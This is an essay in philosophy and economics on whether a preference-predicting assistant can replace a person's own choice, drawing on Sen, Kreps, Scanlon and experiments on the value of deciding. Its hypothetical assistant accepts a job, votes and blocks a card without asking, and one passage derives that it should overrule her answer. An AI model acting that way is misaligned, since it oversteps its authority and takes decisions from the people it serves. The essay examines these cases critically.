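# Choosing and being predicted: can a model of a person's preferences replace the person's choice?

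## The claim that a good prediction can stand in for a choice

A preference model infers what a person prefers and uses this to predict what they will choose. Online shops and streaming services run simple ones. Newer, more ambitious proposals include software that shops or votes for its user and "digital twins", which are language models that answer questions as one particular person would. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed another, the Patient Preference Predictor, to infer what an incapacitated patient would want (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, 2026). All of these raise an older question from philosophy and economics in a practical form. If something else can tell what a person would choose, does the person still need to choose?

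Ana, a hypothetical pharmacist, has used the same software assistant for years. It has her messages, her purchases and everything she has told it about her plans. One evening it orders her mushroom risotto for dinner rather than lamb. A week later it accepts a job for her at a hospital in her home town and turns down a better-paid post in the capital. In the autumn it casts her vote for mayor. Each time it picks what Ana would have picked, and it would have picked the other option if she had preferred that. The dinner is easier to dismiss than the job or the vote. But if she gets what she would have chosen in all three cases, it is not obvious what makes them different.

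### Preferences, profiles and utility functions

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Ana may like both risotto and lamb but prefer the risotto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as comparative evaluations that belong to a person, which distinguishes them from merely liking something and from claiming that one thing is simply better than another. A preference can also depend on circumstances. Hausman points out in his chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that he has no preference between coffee and beer as such, because it depends on the hour, the food and the weather. Ana's ranking may likewise reverse when she eats at her mother's house, so a model of her preferences has to describe each option fully, including the circumstances as well as the dish.

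A preference profile is a record or model of one person's preferences over a set of options. (Voting theorists use the phrase for the list of everyone's rankings.) Economists usually require the rankings in it to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then she ranks x at least as high as z. Someone who prefers risotto to lamb, lamb to soup and soup to risotto violates transitivity. A seller could charge her a small fee for each of three swaps, leaving her with the dish she started with and less money.

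When a ranking of finitely many options has both properties, numbers can represent it. Hausman imagines a woman who lists her options on lined paper, preferred ones on higher rows and ties on the same row, and who then numbers the rows so that higher rows get higher numbers. Any such numbering is a utility function: u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when she prefers x to y. Ana's could give the risotto 3, the lamb 2 and the soup 1, and 100, 7 and 0 would do just as well. These numbers measure neither pleasure nor usefulness, and the gaps between them mean nothing. (For choices under risk, economists use a richer kind of utility function, built from preferences among gambles, in which the relative sizes of the gaps do carry information.)

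The profile would come from the person's observed choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, an approach economists call revealed preference, because he wanted to base consumer theory on what an observer can see people do. If Ana takes the risotto from a menu that also offers lamb, she shows that she ranks the risotto at least as high. One dinner proves little, but suppose that after taking the risotto with lamb on offer, she never chooses the lamb alone from any menu that has both. Economists call this kind of consistency the weak axiom of revealed preference. A theorem shows that if a person's choices from every possible menu satisfy the axiom, an observer can construct from them a complete and transitive ranking that yields each of those choices.

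A preference ranking predicts many choices from little information. Ten dishes make 1,013 different menus of two or more, and a strict ranking of the ten, which takes at most 45 pairwise comparisons to find, determines what Ana takes from each. The numbers also fit the mathematics of maximising under constraints, so an economist can work out what she will buy when prices rise or her pay falls, without asking why she likes mushrooms or how much pleasure they give her. In welfare economics, as Hausman describes it, the objective is to help people move up their preference ranking. The same ranking therefore both forecasts what Ana will do and measures how well she has done, and from there it is a small step to letting the forecast replace her choice. This use of preferences has spread beyond economics. AI alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably on human values, and *Beyond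 Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a prominent approach that defines those values as preferences, drawing on rational choice theory.

Economists disagree, though, about what a choice reveals. Some hold that a preference is just a pattern in choices. Hausman holds that it is a state of mind, which leads to a choice only in combination with the person's beliefs. In his example, Romeo takes poison when he could still elope with Juliet, because he thinks she is dead and not because he prefers death to eloping with her. Hausman adds that if preferences are only patterns in choices, a person has no preferences among options she has never faced. This is a difficulty for defenders of the assistant, because Ana has never chosen between these two jobs and so would have no preference yet for the assistant to match. They could appeal instead to what she would choose if the offers came, but hypothetical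 choices are no more observable than states of mind. The defence of the assistant depends on separating preferences from choices. Sugden makes the related point in *What should economists do now?* that anyone who predicts a choice from a preference already separates the two, because the preference justifies the prediction and the choice makes it true or false.

### Four uses of a prediction

Suppose the assistant has worked out that Ana would take the hospital job. It can keep the prediction on file, share it with Ana, accept the job because she has told it to handle her offers, or accept the job without asking her.

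A stored prediction doesn't affect Ana's choice. Telling her about it may sway her, perhaps by making the hospital job seem like a foregone conclusion, but she still has to say yes or no. The act of choosing is the event in which a person settles on one option, as distinct from the option that results, and it can disappear only when the assistant acts. Pre-emption is acting on a prediction of someone's choice so that the person never makes it. If Ana has given permission, she has at least chosen to delegate, and she can limit or revoke that permission. If she hasn't, the job doesn't result from any decision of hers.

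An argument can easily move from one of these uses to another. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an essay on software that learns a citizen's politics, describes a proxy that advises on candidates, asks questions when it is unsure, and might one day vote if the citizen authorises it. Where the citizen's record makes her position clear, the software "wouldn't even need to consult" her. The confidence of the prediction is the justification for not asking. But however accurate a forecast of Ana's vote becomes, something else has to turn it into a vote.

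Chai and Railton draw a similar distinction for machines in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025). They observe that systems that recognise handwritten digits or identify protein structures do not usually count as agents, because such systems only predict and categorise. They use "agent" broadly enough that even a robotic vacuum cleaner has some claim to the term. In the narrower sense that matters for Ana, an agent decides for itself what to do in light of what it takes to be reasons. Ana is an agent in this narrower sense, but an assistant can act on her behalf, in Chai and Railton's sense, without anyone having shown that it is one too.

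### The replacement argument

The case for letting the assistant go ahead has three premises. Call it the replacement argument.

1. What matters in a choice is that the outcome matches the chooser's preferences.
2. Those preferences are settled before the choice.
3. A model can identify them at least as reliably as the choice would.

Conclusion: the model can settle the matter in the chooser's place, with no loss.

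Better engineering could make only the third premise true. If Ana's preferences are not settled beforehand, there is nothing yet for the assistant to get right, however much data it has. And if matching her preferences is not all that matters, getting them right may not be enough.

Sugden comes close to stating the argument on behalf of an economist who trusts rational-choice theory. If Ana's utility function can be constructed from her past choices and predicts her future ones, the economist asks, why should she worry if a third party who knows the function identifies what is best for her? Sugden himself thinks she has reason to worry. But an economist could realistically hold this position, since the argument's first two premises are close to working assumptions of the discipline. Hausman lists among those assumptions that preferences are stable and "given", meaning known and fixed before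 people choose. He says economists assume this to keep the theory usable and to separate their questions from other questions about decision-making, and he doesn't consider people who deliberate about their preferences irrational. Economists adopt this assumption for convenience, so it is weak evidence about what Ana preferred before the job offers came. The first premise also needs qualifying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people hold that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, and those who tie well-being to preferences usually refine them first, for instance by asking what the person would prefer with full information and in a calm mood.

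Under the third premise, a person's choice indicates what they prefer, but the indication can be wrong. Suppose Ana would have ordered the pasta, not knowing that the sauce contains walnuts, which she hates. An assistant with the recipe orders the risotto instead. This satisfies her preferences better than her own choice would have, but it isn't what she would have chosen. Predicting a choice is therefore different from satisfying a preference. The original case stipulates that the two coincide, but in other cases a defender of the argument has to say which one the model is meant to do.

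The replacement argument often comes with a more radical thesis, that choosing was never more than reading off one's preferences. The economist James Buchanan raised this thesis as a difficulty for his own profession in *What Should Economists Do?* (1964). If a person's utility function is complete in advance, he wrote in a passage that Sugden quotes, "choice becomes purely mechanical". The Fraser Institute's *What Should Economists Do—and Not Do?* (2023) gives the example of someone who is certain that the peach will satisfy her more than the pear, and so has nothing left to decide. Buchanan argued that if he knows what he wants, "a computer can make all of my choices for me", and that if he does not, no computer can derive his utility function, because it does not exist. He meant this as an objection to the economics of fixed preferences, and he thought that real choosing always involves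 some uncertainty about which option is better.

The replacement argument does not depend on the radical thesis. Long division is real work, yet a calculator can do it without any loss to the answer. Weighing two job offers could likewise be a real activity and still be unnecessary. Sugden reports that over five years he faced hundreds of choices between coffee and Coke, and he is fairly sure he never took the Coke. Anyone could have predicted his choices, yet he felt no compulsion; he could have had the Coke and did not want it. This is testimony about how choosing feels, and Buchanan might not have accepted it as proof, but it is evidence against the idea that a predictable choice is no choice at all. A defender of the replacement argument can accept all of this and add that a machine that handed Sugden a coffee would have been right each time.

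### Why the argument appeals

Choosing takes time and effort, and nobody has enough of either to decide everything. AI Frontiers makes this point about voters, who cannot vote every day or spend their days researching dozens of issues. A guide to a single ballot question may run to several dense pages. The essay suggests that with a proxy, ballots could have hundreds of items. People also choose badly, sometimes because they lack a fact, as Romeo did. Others have the facts but are tired, or respond to features of the situation that have little to do with their interests. Sugden's examples are an option labelled the status quo, a detail that catches the eye, and a smaller reward chosen only because it is about to arrive. After a double shift, Ana may order whatever is at the top of the menu, but her fatigue does not affect a profile built from years of her dinners.

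However, the appeal to error supports correcting people's choices rather than predicting them. An assistant that reproduces Ana's choices will also reproduce the ones she makes when tired. To order what she would have ordered when rested, it has to treat some of her choices as mistakes, and somebody has to decide which. Sugden finds in Buchanan the worry that, once preferences are separated from choices, a planner can use her own judgement of what a citizen truly prefers to overrule what he actually chooses. The same findings about context also make it less clear that Ana's choices reflect one stable ranking that the assistant could find.

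The appeal to effort has a different problem. When the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that it can be rational to reduce the burden of deciding, he had in mind people who, as Hausman puts it, typically do not have a ready-made ordering to guide them. Someone who has one can choose with little effort. If Ana already ranks the risotto first, the assistant mainly saves her the trouble of finding out what is on the menu. With the job, however, much of the work may be deciding how to rank a home town against a larger salary. To that extent, the assistant saves her the most effort where it is least certain that her preferences were already settled.

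## Is a menu worth more than its best item? The formal case and Sen's objection

According to the first premise of the replacement argument, what matters in a choice is that the outcome matches the chooser's preferences. Economists have an exact version of this idea in the rule they use to value menus. A menu is the set of options open to the chooser, and the indirect utility rule values it at the utility of the best option on it. For a menu A,

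V(A) = max u(x), for x in A.

Ana's utility function gave the risotto 3, the lamb 2 and the soup 1. A menu with all three dishes is therefore worth 3 to her, and so is a menu with only risotto. The full menu's value drops to 2 if the kitchen runs out of risotto, but stays at 3 if it runs out of anything else.

In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) applied the rule to a consumer's budget set, which contains every bundle of goods she can afford at current prices. If every bundle vanished except the one she was going to buy, she would have no choice, but under standard theory she would be "exactly as well off" as before. An assistant that orders Ana's favourite without asking likewise reduces her menu to one item, and by this rule she loses nothing.

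The rule assumes that freedom of choice is valuable only as a means. Sen points out that defenders of freedom have never agreed on this, and that free-market advocates and socialists are each divided on it. Milton Friedman defended free choice mainly because it is productive, while James Buchanan wanted a defence of democratic liberties that did not rest on their results. Among socialists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justified individual freedoms by their effect on the use of resources, while Marx valued free activity for itself. Sen also objects to the common inference that a person's freedom cannot have shrunk if she would pick the same thing from the smaller menu. Her freedom has shrunk, and the defender of the assistant still has to answer the separate question of whether she is worse off for it.

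### Uncertain tastes and the value of asking

The rule fails in an everyday case. Ana books a table for next week, and the restaurant lets her choose her dish now or on the evening, at the same price. Most people would wait, because they may not know yet what they will feel like eating. But the rule gives Ana no reason to wait, because under it a menu that includes her favourite dish is worth no more than that dish alone.

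Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and he allowed a combination of two menus to be strictly better than either. The indirect utility rule excludes such a combination, since the best item on the combined menu was already on one of the two. With uncertain tastes it is easy to produce. If Ana will want either the risotto or the lamb and cannot tell which, a menu with both beats each dish on its own. Kreps proved that, given one further consistency condition, such a person ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and added up the value of the best item under each:

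V(A) = Σ max u(x, s), for x in A,

where the sum runs over the possible states s of her tastes, and likelier states get larger utilities. Each term in the sum is the old rule again. The menu is worth more than any one of its items only because different items may turn out to be best.

The words "as if" matter because people need not have such a list in mind, and in Kreps's model many different lists fit the same preferences. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, made the list essentially unique by enriching the set of things people choose among. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves by limiting their options, so even within this family of models, more options are not always better. Someone on a diet, for example, may pay extra to eat where there is no cake.

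The same reasoning shows how much asking is worth. Suppose the right dish has a utility of 10 for Ana and the wrong one 4, using the richer kind of utility needed for choices under risk. The assistant is 90% confident that she wants the risotto tonight. If it orders without asking, the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If it asks and she answers correctly, she gets 10, so asking is worth 0.6. At 99% confidence, ordering without asking gives 9.94, and asking is worth only 0.06. In general, at confidence p, asking is worth (1 − p) × 6, which approaches zero as p approaches 1.

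When asking a question has any downside, the assistant should ask only if its confidence is below a certain level. If an interruption reduces Ana's payoff by 0.2, that level is about 96.7%. The same logic applies to the political proxy that consults its user only when her record leaves her position unclear.

All this assumes that Ana always names the right dish. Suppose instead that after a double shift she does so only 95% of the time. Obeying her then yields 9.7, while an assistant that is right 99% of the time yields 9.94 by ignoring her. It would do better still by weighing her answer along with the evidence from years of dinners. This result is uncomfortable, but in this framework a person's choice is valuable only for the information it provides, so the assistant should overrule Ana if the other evidence is strong enough.

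The preference for flexibility doesn't give Ana a reason to make the choice herself either. Kreps's result explains why the menu should stay open until her tastes are known, but it applies no matter who then picks from it. An assistant that waits until the evening and reads her mood correctly will pick the best item in every state, so she gets the full value of the menu. She has no good reason to object if it orders at eight o'clock, though she would if it ordered a week early.

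### Counting the options

Unchosen options might also be valuable in themselves, whatever happens to her tastes. Removing them would then be a loss, however accurate the forecast. To use this idea, an economist needs a way to measure how much freedom a menu offers.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus in this way:

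1. Any two menus with a single item offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. A menu of two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new item to two menus leaves their ranking as it was.

Together these axioms, each of which looks harmless, imply that only the number of options counts. By the first axiom, risotto alone ties with lamb alone. Adding soup to both means, by the third axiom, that risotto-and-soup ties with lamb-and-soup. Soup alone also ties with pasta alone, so adding lamb to both means that lamb-and-soup ties with lamb-and-pasta. Repeating the step shows that any two menus of equal length tie. The second axiom makes two dishes better than one, and adding a further dish to both sides makes three better than two, and so on. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call ranking menus by the number of options a "naive principle".

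Few have wanted to keep the counting rule. It implies that three dishes Ana cannot stand offer her as much freedom as three she loves, and that four she cannot stand offer more. The first axiom already excludes her preferences. The third has trouble with near-duplicates. If a risotto with parsley is added to a menu of only risotto and to a menu of only lamb, the diner who now has lamb and a risotto seems to have gained more than the diner who has two risottos, yet the axiom requires the menus to remain tied. The rule also implies, oddly, that if the assistant reduces ten dishes to one, Ana loses the same amount of freedom whether it leaves her favourite or the dish she likes least. That may be defensible as a claim about freedom, but freedom in this sense cannot be all she has reason to care about.

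Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, report that many writers have responded by taking preferences into account again. Some, including Sen, give weight to the person's own preferences. Others use a collection of preference rankings, which might represent the person's different points of view, the tastes of everyone in her society, or all the preferences that a reasonable person could have. Puppe and Xu call an option essential to a menu if deleting it would reduce the freedom the menu offers. On one natural reading, an option is essential if it is the best on the menu under at least one ranking in the collection. To compare two menus, they combine them, find the options essential to the combined menu, and favor the original menu that contains more of those options.

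Both earlier rules are special cases of this method. It reduces to counting if every option is always essential, and to the indirect utility rule if the only essential option in each menu is the person's favourite. Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010) also derives both rules from a single framework, by varying the collection of rankings. The disagreement between the two rules is therefore largely about which preferences count, and in particular whether the preferences someone might have matter as well as those she actually has.

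Between these extremes, consistency is hard to maintain. Puppe and Xu show that their method can rank menus in a circle. Suppose one menu has three mediocre risottos, another has lamb and soup, and the last has a single excellent risotto. Each dish is essential, except that the mediocre risottos stop being essential when the excellent one is available. The three mediocre risottos then beat lamb and soup by three essential options to two, lamb and soup beat the excellent risotto by two to one, and the excellent risotto beats the mediocre three by one to nil. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* finds a related difficulty in Sen's suggestion that preference information should supplement freedom of choice. The combination gives a transitive ranking only if the person's preferences already incorporate the criterion of freedom. Unchosen options may still have value,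 but these results show that nobody should expect a simple number for what Ana loses without the lamb.

A good preference model sharpens the question. While the assistant is unsure what Ana wants, the lamb is worth keeping on the menu because she may turn out to want it. Once the assistant is certain that she wants the risotto, only rankings she does not hold can make the lamb essential, and a defender of the replacement argument will ask why anyone should care about those. Even someone who does care has so far defended only offering Ana the menu, not letting her order from it herself. Suppose two diners face the same ten dishes, and one orders for herself while the other's companion orders for her. A ranking of menus misses this difference because it compares only the dishes on offer, not who orders.

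### Fasting, garden chairs and the act of choosing

Ten years after his lecture, Sen (1997) argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that the act of choosing can matter even to someone who always does what she ranks highest. Her preferences may depend on the process, including who does the choosing, and she may have to choose before she has finished judging the options. To account for the process, Sen distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is what the person ends up with, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how she came to have it.

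In his best-known illustration, a guest at a garden party sees at once which chair is the most comfortable, and she would be delighted if the host insisted that she sit in it. Left to choose for herself, she takes another. She still thinks the first chair is more comfortable, but she may want to be known as considerate, think it wrong to grab the best seat, dislike the looks she would get, or follow a rule of good manners. (Sen's earlier essay "Rational Fools" argues that some motives of this kind are not preferences at all.) So her ranking of the two chairs depends on who chooses, and she ranks the comfortable one higher only when the host does.

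If the guest's assistant reserves a seat for her, a perfect forecast of her choice points to the plain chair, while a perfect forecast of what she would most like to be given points to the comfortable one. The two forecasts differed in the walnut case because Ana lacked a fact, but the guest isn't missing any. Which chair the assistant should reserve depends on whether the other guests will see the assistant as something like a host or as acting for her. If they see it as acting for her, reserving the best seat is as rude as rushing across the lawn to take it herself.

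The example is awkward for the first premise because what the guest prefers depends on who is choosing. But it doesn't support choosing in person, since this guest does better when somebody else decides. The effect of who chooses can count for or against the assistant, and the garden party by itself shows only that this effect can matter.

Preferences can also depend on the menu. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) discusses an example of Sen's in which a guest is offered a tray of several pears and one apple. He takes a pear because it is impolite to take the last fruit of its kind. If there had been a second apple, he would have taken an apple. This violates Chernoff's condition, a very weak requirement that someone who picks one option and rejects another should not switch to the rejected one merely because the menu has grown. The guest's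 choices are sensible, but no single ranking of fruit fits them.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish Sen's polite guest from a case that looks similar. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner offered steak or fish orders the fish. When the waiter adds that there are also snails and frog's legs, the diner switches to steak. He doesn't want snails, but he takes them as a sign of a good kitchen, and he trusts only a good kitchen with steak. He learns something about the steak from the longer menu, so a model that already knew how good the kitchen was would not need the extra items. The polite guest, by contrast, learns nothing about apples from the second apple. He wants to avoid taking the last one, and no one can describe that preference without mentioning what else is on the tray.

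Fasting, another of Sen's examples, is a stronger objection to the indirect utility rule. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may both eat nothing, but the person who fasts could have eaten. Suppose Ana fasts one day a year, and the assistant, knowing this, cancels her groceries, empties the fridge and blocks her card at every restaurant in town. By the rule she has lost nothing, because not eating was her best option and she can still do it. But she can no longer fast. The assistant correctly forecast that she would fast, then made fasting impossible by acting on the forecast. The case would be different if she had asked for the fridge to be emptied to help her keep her resolution. She would then be more like the dieter who avoids restaurants with cake.

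Fasting requires an unchosen option, as the counting rule would suggest, but the number of unchosen options doesn't matter. One meal in the fridge is enough. The meal has to be there so that leaving it uneaten can be something Ana does, but it doesn't have to be good under any ranking she might have held.

Sen's other reason is that people sometimes have to choose before they have finished judging their options. Ana may have to answer both employers by Friday and still be unable to say which job is better. Sen compares such people with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not decide between them. He distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any other. If the ass cannot rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal. Starving is worse than either, so the ass should have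 eaten one of them. Ana should likewise take one of the jobs. But if she takes the hospital job, an observer who infers preferences from choices will wrongly conclude that she thought it was better.

The indirect utility rule can't assign a value to such a menu because the menu has no best item. This is not yet an objection to letting the assistant pick, since neither pick is a mistake if both jobs are maximal. But it does undermine the idea that a choice is a report on a finished ranking. The replacement argument relies on that idea for its premise that Ana's answer is information the assistant might already have. Incomplete preferences of this kind raise their own problems, but the dependence on who chooses arises even for someone whose ranking is complete.

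### Writing the choice into the outcome

Defenders of standard theory have a good reply to the examples of the chairs and the fruit. They say the apparent inconsistency comes from how the options are described. "Taking an apple" leaves out what the polite guest cares about, which is whether it is the last one. If the options are "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples", his choices are consistent. The guest at the garden party ranks "the comfortable chair, assigned by the host" above "the plain chair, chosen by me", and that above "the comfortable chair, chosen by me". This ranking is consistent and has a utility function like any other. "Going without food" likewise becomes two options, one with food in reach and one without. If Ana cares about deciding for herself, the economist adds "chosen by me" to the description.

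Sen accepts much of this. He says that maximising behaviour can accommodate the process of choice if suitably formulated, although the regularities that standard models assume will then need significant changes. He objects to theories that define outcomes too narrowly, and anyone who gives the redescription reply accepts that those theories did so.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues redescribe the options by pairing each one with the menu it comes from and grouping the pairs that do not differ in any respect the person cares about. For a guest with ordinary manners, taking an apple from a tray with two apples is in the same group as taking one from a tray with five, but taking the only apple is in a different group. Each new option consists of the old option and its group. The paper proves that choices that break Chernoff's condition under the old description can satisfy it under the new one,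 along with all the stronger conditions up to the existence of a complete and transitive ranking.

This has a drawback, which grows with the amount of detail. Suppose the economist treats every difference between menus as relevant, so that each option includes the whole menu it came from. Then no option appears on two menus, and no choice can be inconsistent with any other. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that the consistency conditions then lose their interest, because violating them is logically impossible. A preference model loses more, because Ana's choice from one menu no longer helps predict her choice from another. Under the old description, one strict ranking of ten dishes was enough to predict her choice from any menu of them. With the menu written into every option, the same ten dishes become 5,110 distinct options.

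So the description has to be more specific than "apple" and less specific than "apple, from exactly this tray". How specific it should be depends on what the person cares about, and we can't determine that from her choices alone. Someone who takes a pear when there is one apple left may be polite, or may suspect that the others left the apple for a reason. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that redescribing the options removes the inconsistency but doesn't answer Sen's main point, that nobody can judge whether a pattern of choices is reasonable without knowing the motives behind it.

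The reply still succeeds as a defence of utility theory, but that is not enough to support the replacement argument. Suppose that Ana does care who decides about the job, and that the assistant knows this. Her ranking might be as follows, with illustrative utilities.

| Outcome | Utility for Ana |
|---|---|
| The hospital job, chosen by Ana | 10 |
| The hospital job, chosen by the assistant | 8 |
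| The post in the capital, chosen by Ana | 4 |
| The post in the capital, chosen by the assistant | 2 |

The assistant knows the whole table and makes no errors, but if it accepts the hospital job for Ana, she gets the outcome worth 8. It can bring about the top outcome, worth 10, only by forwarding both offers to her and waiting for her answer. To satisfy a preference for choosing, a model must therefore return the choice to the person. Ana's permission would not remove this requirement. "Chosen by the assistant on Ana's instructions" may well deserve its own line in the table, perhaps a high one, but only Ana can give the instructions.

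If the assistant is right with probability p, asking Ana is now worth (1 − p) × 6 + 2, minus the burden of deciding. Better data shrink the first term but don't change the 2, which is the bonus for choosing. Suppose Ana would sleep badly for a week while weighing the offers, a burden of 1. Even with a perfect forecast, she is better off by 1 if the assistant lets her decide. With the risotto, the bonus for choosing may be zero, and any burden is a reason not to ask her.

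The assistant would gain nothing by making Ana believe she had chosen, for instance by putting the acceptance letter in a pile of things for her to sign. She ranks outcomes by what actually happens, and "chosen by Ana" would be false of this one.

The replacement argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "outcome". If an outcome is just a dish or a job, the assistant can deliver it, but the first premise is false for anyone who cares how she got it. If an outcome also includes who chose, the first premise is safe, but the assistant cannot deliver the outcomes in which she chose for herself. The redescription reply saves the formalism by moving from the narrow sense to the broad one, but the conclusion that the model can settle the matter with no loss holds only in the narrow sense.

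A defender could make the more modest claim that the assistant can learn which decisions Ana wants to make herself, so that it orders her dinner but leaves the decision about the job to her. This is a reasonable way to build an assistant, and nothing in Sen's argument counts against it. But it gives up the general claim that a model can replace her choice, because how much the model may decide now depends on how much Ana minds, and making it more accurate won't let it decide more. Ana may also want to choose for herself which decisions to delegate. If she does, the same reasoning applies to that choice, and the assistant has to ask her at least once where to draw the line.

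The answer then depends on the size of the bonus for choosing, and the formalism doesn't explain why the bonus should be large for a job, small for a dinner, or anything but zero. It treats the bonus as one more taste, like a liking for mushrooms. T. M. Scanlon's account of the value of choice offers reasons for the bonus. Without such reasons, an economist who found that the bonus was 2 and the burden of deciding was 3 would tell the assistant to accept the job on the person's behalf.

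## Why people want to choose for themselves

In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) asked what people gain when an outcome depends on how they respond to a set of options. He thought that people who chose an outcome often have no grounds to complain about it, partly because having the choice was worth something to them. He distinguishes three kinds of value, though he adds that they overlap and that there may be others. A choice has predictive value when it is a good guide to what the person will like, demonstrative value when the result reflects the person's own tastes and judgment, and symbolic value when being denied it would mark the person as less competent than others. A perfect preference model would remove the predictive value of choosing but leave most of the demonstrative value. Its effect on the symbolic value would depend on how the model's owners treated other people.

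### Dinner, presents and furniture

When Scanlon goes to a restaurant, he wants a dish he will enjoy, and his response to the menu is usually a good sign of which dish that is. His choice therefore has predictive value. It has less if he is drunk, doesn't know the cuisine or is trying to impress his companions. Its value also depends on who else could choose, since in an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may be more likely to get a meal he likes if one of them orders for him.

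A preference model can fill the same role as such a friend, and a perfect one has full information about both Scanlon's tastes and the food. His response to the menu then adds no information, just as Ana's answer about the risotto added none, so it no longer has predictive value.

Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although he admits that she would probably get something she liked better if she chose it. The present means more if it reflects his feelings about her and his thoughts about the occasion. By choosing it, he can show that he was willing to spend time on it, remembers what she likes, and has the imagination to find something unusual and amusing. He calls this demonstrative value.

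Suppose an assistant predicts that, after a month of looking for a gift for his wife, a man would choose an old atlas that misspells the name of her home village. The assistant orders it for him. She receives the same atlas, but he hasn't spent a month looking for it and may not have thought about the village at all. If she knows how good the assistant's predictions are, she can infer that he would have done both. That is pleasant to know, but it isn't the same as his having done them.

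The case for letting a model replace a person's choice is stronger with furniture. Scanlon wants to furnish his own apartment, even if a decorator would do it better, because he wants the result to be "produced by and reflect" his own taste. A perfect model would choose exactly the chairs he would have bought, so the apartment would reflect his taste. A defender of replacement can add that his taste also produced the result, since the model learned that taste from his earlier purchases.

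Another of Scanlon's examples suggests a reply. He wants to write his own lectures, even though a talented graduate student might write better ones. If a student who had read all his work wrote, word for word, the lecture he would have given, the ideas would in some sense come from Scanlon. But the student would have written the lecture, and Scanlon would be taking undeserved credit if he presented it as his own. Similarly, the furniture model draws on his taste, but he doesn't exercise that taste himself. How much that matters depends on the purchase, and it probably doesn't matter for a doormat.

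Scanlon feels even more strongly about choosing his own career, where he works and how he lives. This helps explain why Ana's bonus for choosing might be large for the job and close to zero for dinner. By taking the hospital job, she can show how much her home town matters to her compared with money, while choosing risotto on a weekday evening shows very little.

A choice has symbolic value when people normally make it for themselves unless they are incompetent. Taking it away from someone then implies a low opinion of them. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even though he expects a worse meal, because he doesn't want to admit in public how little he knows about food and wine. Better predictions do not remove this reason. If software ordered for every diner, nobody would look ignorant, and people might soon stop expecting each other to order. But an employer who let software pick pension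 plans for its cleaners and not for its managers would insult the cleaners, even if the software picked well. Scanlon similarly says that paternalistic laws are easier to justify if they do not single out a group as inferior.

### What people pay to keep a decision

Scanlon is describing his own wishes, and other people may not share them. Economists have tried to measure how much money people will give up to make a decision themselves. Someone may refuse to delegate only because she expects to choose better than the delegate would, which is a matter of predictive value. An experiment therefore has to measure that expectation or remove it.

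Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people value the right to make a decision apart from its consequences. In their experiment, the participant who held this right chose a project and put effort into it, which affected another participant's earnings as well as her own. She first stated the terms on which she would give up the right. Later she valued gambles equivalent to keeping it and giving it up, but with no decision attached. If she had insisted on a clearly better gamble before giving up the right, she must have valued the right itself. A large majority of participants valued it beyond the payoffs it brought. However, the right included power over someone else's earnings, so they may have wanted that power as well as control of their own affairs.

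*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) reports an experiment in which choosing gave participants no power over others. Of the 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, 86 took part in the main versions. Each participant saw 20 reasoning questions for 15 seconds apiece. She would later answer ten of them, and an anonymous partner would answer the other ten. After seeing each question, she estimated the chance of a correct answer. She learned only after making these estimates that she would also choose between pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet paid $20 if she answered a certain question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different one correctly. When she chose, she saw her two earlier estimates but not the questions.

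Suppose she had put her own chance at 55% and her partner's at 60%. By her own estimates, the bet on herself is worth $11 on average and the bet on her partner $12, so she gives up an average of a dollar if she bets on herself.

People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves rather than their partner half the time, but participants did so in 59.9% of their choices. Overconfidence explains part of the difference, since participants' own estimates of their chances would have justified betting on themselves 56.3% of the time. Owens and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.6 percentage points, about a third of the difference, to a preference for control. They estimate that participants paid an average of $0.62 to $1.19 for control, or 8% to 15% of average earnings from a bet. Most people may have had no such preference. Of the 69 participants who behaved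 as if they had a consistent price for control, 45 paid nothing by the stricter of two estimates, 18 paid to rely on themselves, and six paid to rely on their partner.

Every participant in the quiz chose her own bets, though, and some paid to have the money depend on their own reasoning. The quiz therefore doesn't quite measure a wish to choose. Paying for this is more like Scanlon writing his own lectures than ordering his own dinner.

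*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) reports a design that comes closer to isolating the act of choosing. The researchers recruited 1,422 people online and had each make ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery stayed the same while a program adjusted the top prize of the other to find a pair between which the person was indifferent. The researchers then measured how much the person would pay to pick from that pair herself instead of having someone else pick for her. If she really is indifferent, the other person can't pick wrongly, so her choice has no predictive value.

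People still paid an average of 5% of the expected value to choose, but this average combines opposite preferences. Of the participants, 53.8% paid to choose, giving up an average of 14% of the expected value, and 27.1% paid to have the other person choose, giving up an average of 9%. The other 19.1% would not pay for either. Freundt and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the experiment with university students in a laboratory.

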